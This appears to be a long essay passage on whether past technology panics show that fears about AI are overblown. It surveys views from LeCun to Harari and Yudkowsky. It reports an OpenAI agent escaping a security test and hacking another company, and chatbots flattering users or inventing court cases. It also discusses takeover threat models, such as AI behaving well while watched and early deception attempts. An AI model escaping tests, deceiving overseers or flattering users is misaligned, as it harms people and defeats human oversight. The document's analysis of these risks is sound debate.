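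LeCun's other recent complaints are about the people issuing the warnings and the systems they describe. *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he called predictions of mass job losses "extremely destructive" and said they were making high school students depressed. When the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, he dismissed the drama as "BS from self-delusion". telecomlive's *Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s latest model that has everyone scared, as ‘Drama’* explains that he was responding to a security company's claim that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. Other researchers can test that claim, and the history of coffee has no bearing on it. LeCun also has an interest in the dispute, because he left Meta,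 where he was chief AI scientist, and founded a company to develop an alternative to the language models that Anthropic and its rivals sell.

Newer writers make much the same historical argument. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* draws on Techlashed, an interactive timeline of technology panics that Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University built largely with AI. Dossier picks out nine panics, calls the record "lopsided to the point of being nearly one-sided", and extends the argument to complaints about the water and electricity that AI data centres use. At least two of the nine don't belong on a list of failed panics. There is no sign that the Athenians panicked about writing, and researchers still disagree about social media. One reader commented that television, video games and the internet, the last three entries, were still destroying families.

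Maynard's timeline doesn't mean he agrees with Dossier's conclusion. The *Responsible Innovation* page of his own initiative, Future of Being Human, lists the timeline beside articles expressing concern about removing guardrails from AI.

In *Everything is (going to be) awesome*, Westenberg answers two viral predictions of economic upheaval by saying that pessimists have "the best narratives and the worst track record". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic, said that many of its researchers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The engineer Bryan Cantrill replied with a story from his youth, when he caused a needless panic among people who knew less about technology than he did (Willison, 2026).

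Others have become more worried about AI. The programmer Fernando Borretti used to be an optimist, partly because automation had replaced 99% of the jobs people did in 1790 without causing mass unemployment. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) explains why he is now extremely concerned.

### What the argument still establishes

Most people who make this argument concede that it doesn't prove AI safe. Andreessen writes that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, and that "the mere existence of a moral panic" does not mean there is nothing to worry about. Feifer allowed that the fears of 2018 might prove justified, and Dossier grants that this time could be different. The Decoder reports a post in which LeCun wrote that nobody should dismiss a risk just because it causes fear, although he also called AI doomsayers "apocalyptic cults".

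Grady and Castro concede the most, accepting that some harms may have been real risks that never arrived because societies and markets often adapted. This undermines their advice to wait. In 1942 the American musicians' union, fearing that records would put its members out of work, banned them from recording. By Grady and Castro's own account, the fears subsided after the union won royalties in return for winding down the ban. If the musicians had waited calmly for the last stage of the cycle, they might never have got the royalties. Waiting also risks acting too late, the problem Collingridge described.

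The cycle also has no set length. Grady and Castro expected fear to fall as people became familiar with generative AI, noting that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. More than three years later, people inside the industry are still issuing dire warnings. That doesn't refute the cycle, since worry about novels lasted for generations, but legislators who follow Grady and Castro's advice can't know how long to wait.

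The argument does establish that the amount of fear is a poor measure of danger. A worried parent, a frightening headline or an open letter with 25,000 signatures should not persuade anybody without good reasons behind it. The argument also justifies some suspicion of laws that politicians draft while the public is frightened.

The history of past panics can't refute specific reasons for thinking that AI is dangerous, and Andreessen doesn't use it that way. He says that attacking people's motives is not enough, then argues that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that predictions of extinction are unscientific because nobody has said what would falsify them. Neither claim depends on the history of panics. If AI systems can't pursue goals, they won't decide to kill anyone, even if every past warning about a new medium was correct. If they can, the fact that coffee proved harmless doesn't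 make them safe. Andreessen is right to ask for a testable hypothesis, but his own claim that AI has no goals needs testing too.

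## The view that AI is a new medium with large but ordinary effects

Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals also appeals to people who don't share his optimism. Some scholars group today's AI systems with printing presses and government departments, which had no goals of their own and still transformed societies. Others compare AI to electricity and expect it to change a great deal, but over decades. Both groups draw on history, as Andreessen does, but neither treats the old worries as foolish.

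### A technology for using what other people know

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) calls the usual debate about AI as an intelligent agent "fundamentally misconceived". The paper is about large models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators. To build a chatbot, a company uses an enormous amount of text written by people to estimate which words are likely to follow which. It then pays people to rate the chatbot's answers and adjusts the model to match their ratings. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore relying on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants, while seeming to deal only with a machine.

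In this respect a large model is a cultural technology like writing or libraries, a means of storing, organising and passing on what people know. Farrell and colleagues also call it a social technology, like a market or a bureaucracy. Social technologies simplify a complicated world enough for people to act on it. A buyer who sees a price knows what a thing costs without knowing how anyone made it. But simplifying loses information, and the loss can be serious. Central banks watched a few key figures before 2008 and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

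The choice of what to throw away also favours some people over others. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. This made trade easier, but grain elevator owners could blend poor grain with just enough good grain to sell the mixture at the higher grade. Farmers felt the owners were stealing from them but found it hard to organise against rules that looked merely technical.

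Farrell and colleagues have similar worries about large models. A model is most accurate about what appears often in its training data and least accurate about anything rare or new, so it could make culture more uniform. The few companies that own the models could keep most of the money and leave little for the people who write the text. Office workers could lose their jobs, as typists and clerks did. Farrell and colleagues also say it was reasonable to worry that print and television would spread misinformation, though people who compile lists of panics usually treat those worries as mistakes.

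They deny that making models bigger will turn them into agents. They accept that somebody might build an artificial agent one day, but they wrote in 2025 that all existing systems were very far from human capacities such as learning about a changing world and then designing new goals. A system could fall well short of that high standard and still do harm by pursuing an assigned goal in a way that nobody approved. Companies now connect large models to tools and let them work alone, and we can't predict what a model will do with those tools just from knowing that it learned from other people's words. One of OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and hacked another company, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.

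### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument more on how slowly AI will change things than on what kind of thing it is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can have large effects. They reject the idea of a superintelligence that leaves people helpless, and they think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They still expect accidents, misuse, inequality and companies that cut corners on safety.

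In their account, four things have to happen before an invention changes society. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws adapt to them. Narayanan used programming as an example in his slides for a World Bank conference. Language models are the method and AI code editors are the product. Early adopters use the editors to write simple apps, and in the last stage people might have custom software.

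Each step can be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment.

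Even a technology that works can take decades to raise productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity's productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and hiring and training them differently.

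Their confidence about safety comes instead from the methods engineers already use on other complicated systems. These include audits, alarms, limits on what a system can access, and automatic cut-offs like the ones regulators added to stock exchanges after the "flash crash" of 2010. They doubt that companies can make an AI system safe just by training it to share human values, and they think that having a person approve every decision would either waste the benefits of automation or turn into rubber-stamping. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

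Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) to correct misreadings. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems begin improving themselves. They also think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything, which is a good reason to examine their claim about speed.

### Trying a tool and reorganising work around it

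People who think AI is spreading quickly usually cite ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months, as Grady and Castro did. Earlier media took much longer to reach most people. Printers had set up in 205 European cities by 1500, but most Europeans still couldn't read. Radio reached nine in ten New York households about 16 years after the first American public broadcasts. About one in ten American households had a television in 1950, and nearly nine in ten did by 1960. About one in seven American adults used the internet in 1995, and about half did by 2000.

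These figures measure different things. A family that bought a television in the 1950s spent a lot of money and usually watched it every evening, while a person can become a ChatGPT user by typing one question out of curiosity, without paying anything. The usual chart compares ChatGPT with companies such as Facebook, which was of little use until a person's friends had joined, and Netflix, which charged a subscription. The guide points out that the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and that Threads was later something of a disappointment.

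According to the guide, ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year after it reached 100 million. At its early pace of 50 million new users a month, it would have had about 700 million. But the slowdown didn't last, and in October 2025 OpenAI said that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, which is far too many to dismiss as curious early adopters.

Time spent is a better measure than the number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But people used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. The share has probably risen since companies began selling agents that can work on a task for hours, but it would have to rise much further before most people's jobs looked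 different.

Surveys of professionals can mislead in the same way. The American Medical Association found that most doctors were using AI, but it counted software that types up their dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. That can be true of chatbots even if offices and hospitals change as slowly as factories once did. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI feels much faster than earlier technologies, and attribute this to how it reaches people. In the 1990s people got used to the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and more websites opened, but a new AI feature reaches everyone on the same day, so everyone has to decide at once whether to use it.

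One of their own examples suggests that habits can change faster than they expect. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. They treat this as a sign of how slowly people take up new capabilities. But then OpenAI changed the default so that GPT-5 chose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without users having learned anything new.

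### Harms that don't have to wait

Slow change in organisations gives workers and governments time to prepare, but it does little to slow criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their argument about jobs but thought the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. They answer that whether misuse does serious damage depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

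Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When the internet was new, self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. People responded by fixing browsers and operating systems and by paying outsiders to report flaws. Later, researchers built tools that find flaws far faster than any person can, and released them freely. Defenders used them too, and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan think the same can happen with AI, but they don't expect it to go smoothly. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended now.

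They would rather spend money on those defences than stop companies releasing powerful models, because they expect others to match any new model within months. That is a reasonable argument against lasting bans. But a few months' delay could matter a great deal to a hospital that hasn't fixed its software. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

Effects on users' minds don't depend on organisations changing either. A lonely teenager can start confiding in a chatbot tonight. The guide admits that most observers didn't expect AI companions to become so popular, or some users to develop delusions after chatbots kept agreeing with them. Slow diffusion is therefore a much better reason to be calm about mass unemployment than about the fears in Orben's history.

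In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong raises a different objection, that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is logically correct. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires that the effects be slow enough for people to respond, and that people do respond.

### How long the remedies took

Farrell and colleagues list some of the safeguards people built against damage from earlier technologies. For print, these include editors, peer review and libel law. For markets, these include deposit insurance, which repays savers when a bank fails, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. They stress that people inside and outside each industry had to work hard for these safeguards.

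Laws and institutions took centuries to adapt to print. Venice didn't appoint anyone to revise books until 46 years after its first press arrived. Britain passed the first general copyright law to give rights to authors in 1710, about 260 years after Gutenberg, partly because publishers had lost their old monopoly and wanted new protection. Libel law existed much earlier, but for a long time it mainly protected powerful people from criticism. In England, truth was not a defense to criminal libel until 1843. Scientific journals began in 1665, but most did not routinely send papers to outside reviewers until the twentieth century.

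Regulation came faster for broadcasting. The United States set up a radio commission in 1927, less than seven years after regular broadcasts began. A court had ruled the year before that the government couldn't enforce the frequencies it assigned, and stations began drowning each other out. Broadcasters themselves wanted the interference stopped, which made it easy to agree on a regulator, but preventing interference doesn't protect listeners from demagogues.

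Some remedies came only after a disaster. Congress created deposit insurance in 1933 and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, after the stock market crash and thousands of bank failures. Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, mines, meatpacking and aviation, where companies competed by cutting corners on safety until regulators held them responsible for the consequences. They find this encouraging because the same kind of rules could work for AI. The timing is less encouraging, since American steamboats had been exploding for decades before Congress gave inspectors real power in 1852.

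Narayanan and Kapoor have a better example in driverless cars. Waymo was cautious and is ahead of Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and began shutting down. Regulators could revoke a licence as soon as they saw a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media turned out differently, and companies don't need a licence to offer a chatbot to millions of people.

Their remedies for AI also depend on competent government. They want legislators to fund defences, agencies to cooperate and officials to warn hospitals and schools quickly, yet they describe the American government as bad at all of this. They think this weakness is why emergency powers look so tempting. They may be right that better government is the best solution, but an ordinary technology can still do great damage while a country fails to govern it.

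### The Luddites

Sometimes people eventually adapt, but too late for those affected first. In the 1810s, bands of English textile workers broke into workshops at night and smashed the machines that were replacing them. They called themselves Luddites after Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly wrecked two knitting frames in 1779. According to Transformer, most were skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships and expected a decent living in return. They never numbered more than a few thousand, in an industry that employed up to a million people.

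The state first responded by protecting the machines. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Lord Byron argued against the bill in his first speech to the House of Lords, saying that only "absolute want" could have driven the machine-breakers to violence, but few others supported them. Most people had no trade to lose and could look forward to cheaper cloth.

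Industrialisation eventually made people far richer and longer-lived than their ancestors. But for about three decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits rose while workers' wages and living standards did not. Economic historians call this Engels' Pause, after Friedrich Engels, who noticed it while living in Manchester. They still argue about how bad it was and how much machines were to blame, since Britain was also at war with France until 1815 and food was expensive. A weaver who was 20 in 1810 would have been 50 by the time conditions clearly improved. Parliament appointed its first factory inspectors in 1833, two decades after the Luddite attacks, to limit children's working hours.

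The Luddites and the factory owners could both be right, because machines could ruin the Luddites while making Britain rich. Anyone who says that people adjusted to the power loom should say which people, and when. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many copywriters and translators have already lost their jobs to AI. Even if the economy creates better jobs in 2050, they won't help a 55-year-old translator much.

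Transformer predicts that opposition to AI will fail, as the Luddites did, because more people stand to gain from cheap legal advice than to lose their jobs as lawyers. It also says the politics might differ this time because AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers, who have far more influence over governments and newspapers than textile workers did. These professionals might win help for everyone who loses work, or protect only their own professions.

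### Faster research

In Orben's cycle, evidence of a harm comes too late for people to respond in time. She and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University returned to this problem in *Science* in 2025. The University of Cambridge, where Orben works, reports that they blame technology companies as well as the slow pace of research.

They describe a cycle in which technology companies leave the study of harm to university scientists, who have little money and can't get the data they need. The scientists therefore can't produce good evidence of cause and effect in time. Governments can't regulate without that evidence, and companies that don't expect regulation have little reason to pay for safety research. The products also change every week, so a study may be out of date before it is published.

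Orben and Matias propose registries where the public can report harm from technology, as people already report polluted rivers. They also want governments to act on "minimum viable evidence", enough to begin testing a remedy while researchers are still investigating the harm. Panels of the public, or of experts who can judge quickly, would decide how much is enough. If a company blocked independent research and kept its own safety tests secret, the panel would require less evidence before trying a remedy on that company's product. Orben and Matias suggest that an independent body could also rank products by their potential for harm, as is already done for chemicals, to encourage companies to develop safer ones.

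A registry would help people notice unexpected problems, such as the delusions that surprised the observers Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But its reports, like those of suicides that people connected with *Werther*, couldn't show how common a problem is or what caused it. Publicity would also bring in more reports, so a panic could make a harm seem to grow.

Requiring less evidence before acting will mean responding to some false alarms. How much that matters depends on the remedy. A company could limit late-night conversations for half of its teenage users, compare their sleep and mood with the other half's, and drop the limit if it made no difference. A ban is harder to test and undo, so it should require stronger evidence.

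## The view that AI breaks the pattern

The remedies for print and broadcasting all depended on somebody being in charge of the press or the transmitter. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the same cannot be assumed of AI. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying at a London event in October 2026 that people compare AI with earlier technologies "usually in order to downplay its importance, or the danger". He argues that a printing press or an atom bomb does nothing until a person decides how to use it, but AI systems can make decisions by themselves.

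Harari has made this argument for years, though his wording has changed. In 2023 he still called AI "the first tool in history" of its kind (Fortune, 2023). He now says it isn't a tool at all. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he compared it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026).

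Two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible agree that it is unlike earlier inventions. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, started a non-profit called LawZero in 2025 to look for safer ways of building AI. That October both men and Harari signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it.

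Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take this view furthest. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. Clara Collier complains of "premises that aren't fully explained" in her review of the book, *More Was Possible*.

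The general case for treating AI as an exception has at least four premises: AI chooses and acts, it replaces the judgment people used to adapt to earlier media, it can help build its successors, and some of its failures would be irreversible. Each needs to be examined separately, because an argument against one often doesn't weaken the others.

### AI chooses and acts

One test of whether an AI system is an agent is whether it will look for another way to reach a goal when somebody blocks the first one. *AI futures* (2026), an account of Harari's ideas, uses a looser test. It says AI has agency because it doesn't always do what its creators ask. A chatbot may flatter a user, for example, or invent court cases for a legal brief. But a car with faulty brakes would also pass that test, because it doesn't do what its makers ask either. Researchers can run the stricter test on AI systems, but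 they can't learn the result from history.

Among earlier media, social media feeds come closest to making choices. Software ranks the posts, so no employee approves each one a user sees. But this software mostly picks from what people have already written, and it can only change the order.

Harari's best comparison for AI is with mercenaries. Digital Watch reports that at Davos he told the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots, then lost his country to the mercenaries. They are a better precedent for AI agents than printing presses are, but the precedent is mixed, because rulers hired mercenaries for centuries and many took their pay and went home.

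If AI systems act on their own, asking who owns them is no longer enough to judge the danger. RTLM was dangerous because of the people who ran it, but an AI agent could do damage that neither its maker nor its user intended.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that language models are not agents. It says that they only predict, while ordinary software, which engineers design and understand, sets the goals and carries out the plans. In *Resources for Chapter 2*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI is "grown, not crafted", meaning that engineers set up a training process instead of writing the system's rules by hand. They also argue that predicting and steering blend together, since predicting the world well may require doing experiments. The Reason article answers that a model that can't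 do experiments will predict less well. That is a good reply, but the design it describes is going out of date. Companies now train models on multi-step tasks and reward them for succeeding, so the training itself shapes how the models plan.

Even a system that really does choose may be harmless. Arthur Samuel's program chose its own moves in the 1950s, but it could only play checkers. The danger of agency depends on how capable the system is and what it can affect. Bengio's plan to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own makes sense only if agency is a design choice, not an automatic result of intelligence.

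Harari thinks capable agents will be impossible to control. The Nerve quotes him saying that a less intelligent being has never controlled a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. In 2025 Hinton gave a counterexample, a baby who controls its mother. He suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct, though he admitted he didn't know how. Harari himself gives another counterexample in Gardels's interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, where he points out that nuclear physicists in Iran take orders from theologians. Intelligence alone evidently doesn't decide who is in charge. But these physicists are not much cleverer than the theologians, and Harari also mentions the dozens of Roman emperors whom powerful subordinates overthrew, murdered or manipulated.

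### AI replaces the judgment people used to adapt

People adapted to print by learning to judge what they read, and by relying on editors, teachers and scientists to judge it for them. Harari expects AI to take over much of this judging. He told Gardels that AI systems are deciding who gets a loan or a job and what grade a student receives. He also worries about children who may, from birth, spend more time with AI than with people.

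Kramer's *Malleus maleficarum* may be the nearest precedent. A magistrate who had never tried a witch could follow its instructions instead of working out for himself what counted as evidence. But other judges could read the book and disagree, and higher courts in several countries eventually demanded better proof. Unlike a chatbot, the handbook also couldn't advise a judge on the particular woman in front of him.

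If people hand over their judgment in this way, it is less reassuring that they adapted before. Jeff Jarvis, a writer on the history of print, told the World Economic Forum (2024) that he studies the arrival of printing for lessons about adaptation, so that people can decide what to hold on to. His advice is sensible, but it assumes that people will still make those decisions themselves.

The neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who interviewed Harari at Davos, doubted that people would stop valuing human thought. She said they still enjoy the Olympics, although many animals and machines can beat the athletes. Harari replied that thinking is different because people define themselves by it. Tracey is probably right about what people enjoy, but nobody employs runners to carry letters anymore, even though people still run races. Thinking could likewise survive as a hobby while machines make the important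 decisions.

A better objection is that people have long delegated judgment without losing it. Banks used scoring formulas for loans decades before chatbots existed. Applicants complained, regulators made rules, and people refused by one bank could try another. The same could happen with AI, provided the banks don't all rely on the same model and each still has someone who knows how to assess a loan. Human approval won't help much if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it tends to become a rubber stamp.

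Some of Harari's claims about judgment go too far. He says AI will take over everything made of words, including law and religion. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but couldn't write commentaries on it, while AI can. This is a real difference, but a commentary has authority only if believers grant it. Print weakened the clergy's hold on scripture because laypeople chose to trust their own reading. Likewise, an AI that knew the Talmud better than any rabbi would remain an adviser until a congregation decided to obey it.

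### AI can help build its successors

Printing presses never designed better presses, although printed manuals helped the people who did. Computers come much closer to designing their successors, since engineers have for decades used each generation of computers to design chips for the next. Computers improved very fast as a result, but at a fairly steady pace and with people directing the work.

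Harari told Gardels that AI will eventually decide which new AIs to develop. If AI did most of the work of improving AI, progress might speed up sharply. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have to handle major challenges far faster than its institutions were designed to, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for calm depend on slow change, so they would be much weaker in that case.

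The economist Robin Hanson attacked this idea in 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky later published as a book. They discussed an imaginary company, UberTool, which claims that its tools for making tools will improve so much that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains or human brains. He thinks AI is on that scale. They therefore disagree about speed partly because they disagree about whether AI is a better tool or a new kind of mind.

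Arithmetic also suggests a limit on how much AI can speed up AI research. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work instantaneous, while people do the other 20% at their old speed. Research then goes at most five times as fast, however good the AI becomes. The limit disappears only when AI does everything, including the work that people find hardest to hand over, and even then experiments take time and computing power. But a fivefold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into two, which is faster than most legislatures work. The limit is therefore a much stronger objection to predictions of an overnight takeover than to predictions of a few years in which nobody can keep up.

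### Some failures can't be undone

Every medium that caused deaths did irreversible harm. According to Mediafax's *Yuval Noah Harari la Forumul Economic de la Davos*, Harari said at Davos that people can't test AI's consequences without living through them, and that the effects are irreversible. By that standard AI is no different from print, because nobody could have tested the Reformation in advance and the western Church never reunited.

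Yudkowsky and Soares mean something narrower, a failure that leaves nobody to try again. They set out the argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another part of the book's supplement. Developers have to align an AI, which means giving it goals that people would accept, before it is powerful enough to kill everyone. They can test the alignment safely only before that point, but it has to hold afterward.

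Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it can seize power to making a colleague called Bob mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still deny him the job. Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking it could seize power, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about. If the AI has designed smarter successors, the developers will also have tested the wrong system. Yudkowsky and Soares say having several superintelligences police each other doesn't avoid the problem, because that scheme would also have to work the first time.

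A milder example is the space probe Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976 and which Yudkowsky (2026) discusses in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Engineers could send it software updates, but nobody could repair it in person if the updating mechanism broke. In 1982 they sent an update that accidentally misdirected its antenna, and they never regained contact. Steven Adler, in his review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a space agency can at least pay for another attempt.

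Among earlier media, radio in a dictatorship comes closest to this kind of failure. A regime that controls every station can silence the people who would point out its mistakes. It took foreign armies to end Nazi rule, and they could do it because Hitler didn't control the whole world. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* describes Harari's similar fear that a totalitarian regime built with AI could prevent anyone from exposing it.

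The main objection is that developers can learn from failures they survive. The discussion under *Irretrievability* quotes three researchers who have made this argument. Paul Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to teach people a lot about alignment. Sam Marks thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, and Joe Carlsmith thinks developers might catch early attempts to take over. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never said people would learn nothing, and that what matters is whether they will learn enough.

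One commenter calls this a quantitative disagreement about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. That seems right, and nobody knows how much will. If a superintelligence could kill everybody, it is hard to dispute that people might get only one attempt with it. But that doesn't show the attempt would fail, since some space probes land safely the first time.

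### Every generation thinks its medium is unique

People also described earlier media as unlike anything before them. Gruenberg thought radio left parents more helpless in some respects, and Tristan Harris made a similar claim about social media. People who don't believe AI is exceptional can therefore reply that such claims have been made before.

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI "a technology like any other" in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, and thinks engineers can make reasonable predictions about it by studying what it does. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places the fear of AI after earlier fears of nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and observes that none of these has destroyed civilisation. *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* describes a widespread human bias towards predictions of disaster.

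The history of media panics is a good reason not to trust the feeling that a new medium is unprecedented. If people feel this about every new medium, the feeling can't be used to identify the ones that are. Harari calls the present potentially the most important moment in the evolution of life. Neither how momentous this sounds nor how alarmed he seems is a reason to believe it.

The argument is much weaker against a specific difference that others can check. Gruenberg was correct that radio could enter a home in a way that books could not, but the ruin that parents feared did not follow. Radio could also reach many listeners at once, and broadcasters in Rwanda used it to incite genocide. Both differences were real, but people needed further evidence to know whether they were dangerous. The atom bomb was also unlike earlier weapons, and the similar claims that admirers of dynamite and the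 machine gun had made did not make it any less powerful.

Someone can accept that AI differs from earlier media without rejecting all historical comparisons. In *HARARI'S 2030s*, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek (2026) shares Harari's premise that language is becoming an agent in its own right, but he writes in the subtitle that every big technological breakthrough opens a path to "new barbarism".

Some critics reply that the differences can't be checked. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called their answer to Yudkowsky and Soares *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the debate. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrongly predicted mass starvation, and demands a date by which he will admit he was wrong.

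Critics can fairly demand a date from someone who predicts doom by a certain year, but the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, so a year without superintelligence can't refute it. Other parts of the case are easier to test. Researchers can observe whether an AI gets round an obstacle, whether people who use AI stop checking its answers, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The complaint that the case can't be tested is strongest against the claim that some failures would be final, because the only direct test is the disaster itself, and people have to judge from weaker systems instead.

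### Which fear needs which premise

Someone can believe that AI acts and still doubt that it will soon design its own successors. That person has good reason to worry about agents that break into computers or ignore instructions, and to want reliable ways to stop them. But if progress is slow enough, people may be able to correct each generation of AI before building the next.

Loss of control requires an AI that acts and is capable enough to resist correction. It doesn't require AI to build its successors, since people might build a dangerous system themselves, but a sudden acceleration would leave less time to notice the danger. Extinction requires still more. A review in Lawfare argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman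 system. A reader might put the chance at 70% each that alignment fails, that the misaligned AI would then win, and that nothing happens beforehand to prevent it. If each estimate assumes the earlier conditions hold, the chance of disaster is about 34%, which is far from the book's certainty but still an appalling risk.

Technology can cause job losses even if none of the four premises holds. Power looms ruined weavers' livelihoods without making any decisions. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* argues that the Luddites cared about who controlled the technology and what it did to people. Harari shares some of this concern. In Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview in a Slovenian magazine, he explains why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. AI that could replace human judgment in most work would make job losses worse,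 because displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

A chatbot can harm users' minds without wanting anything. Even if it only predicts words, it can flatter a lonely person or encourage a delusion. If people come to rely on it instead of thinking, the harm to them could be lasting, even though society can still learn from it and change the product. Proof that AI will never escape human control would therefore not reassure parents whose child confides only in a chatbot.

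## How much a record of false alarms can prove

Many warnings about new inventions have come to nothing, and many people find that reassuring about AI. In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to work out why. He criticized the comparison of AI with coffee, which he reduced to the argument that people once worried about something that turned out fine, so AI will turn out fine. He thought this was like arguing that because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish, AI is a fish.

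He looked for a better version of the argument and didn't find one. One possible version is that technologies rarely go wrong, which doesn't explain why people make the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Another is that the world has never ended, but those two scares were about mass death rather than extinction, and mass deaths have happened, as in the Black Death and the Second World War.

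Alexander then noticed that his own side does the same thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had liked this story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible, but he admitted that it has the same form as the coffee argument. Experts were wrong about one supposed impossibility, but they have been right about others, such as perpetual motion machines. A single counterexample refutes only people who claim to be absolutely certain, and few people do. It doesn't show that experts are likely to be wrong in any other case.

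A long list of examples might do better, by reminding people how often alarms are false. Alexander replies that anyone who uses such a list must also show that false alarms are more common than cases where people ignore a real danger, as they did for years with tobacco and leaded petrol. He doubts anyone has shown this, but concedes that requiring it would rule out over 90% of what people say in such debates.

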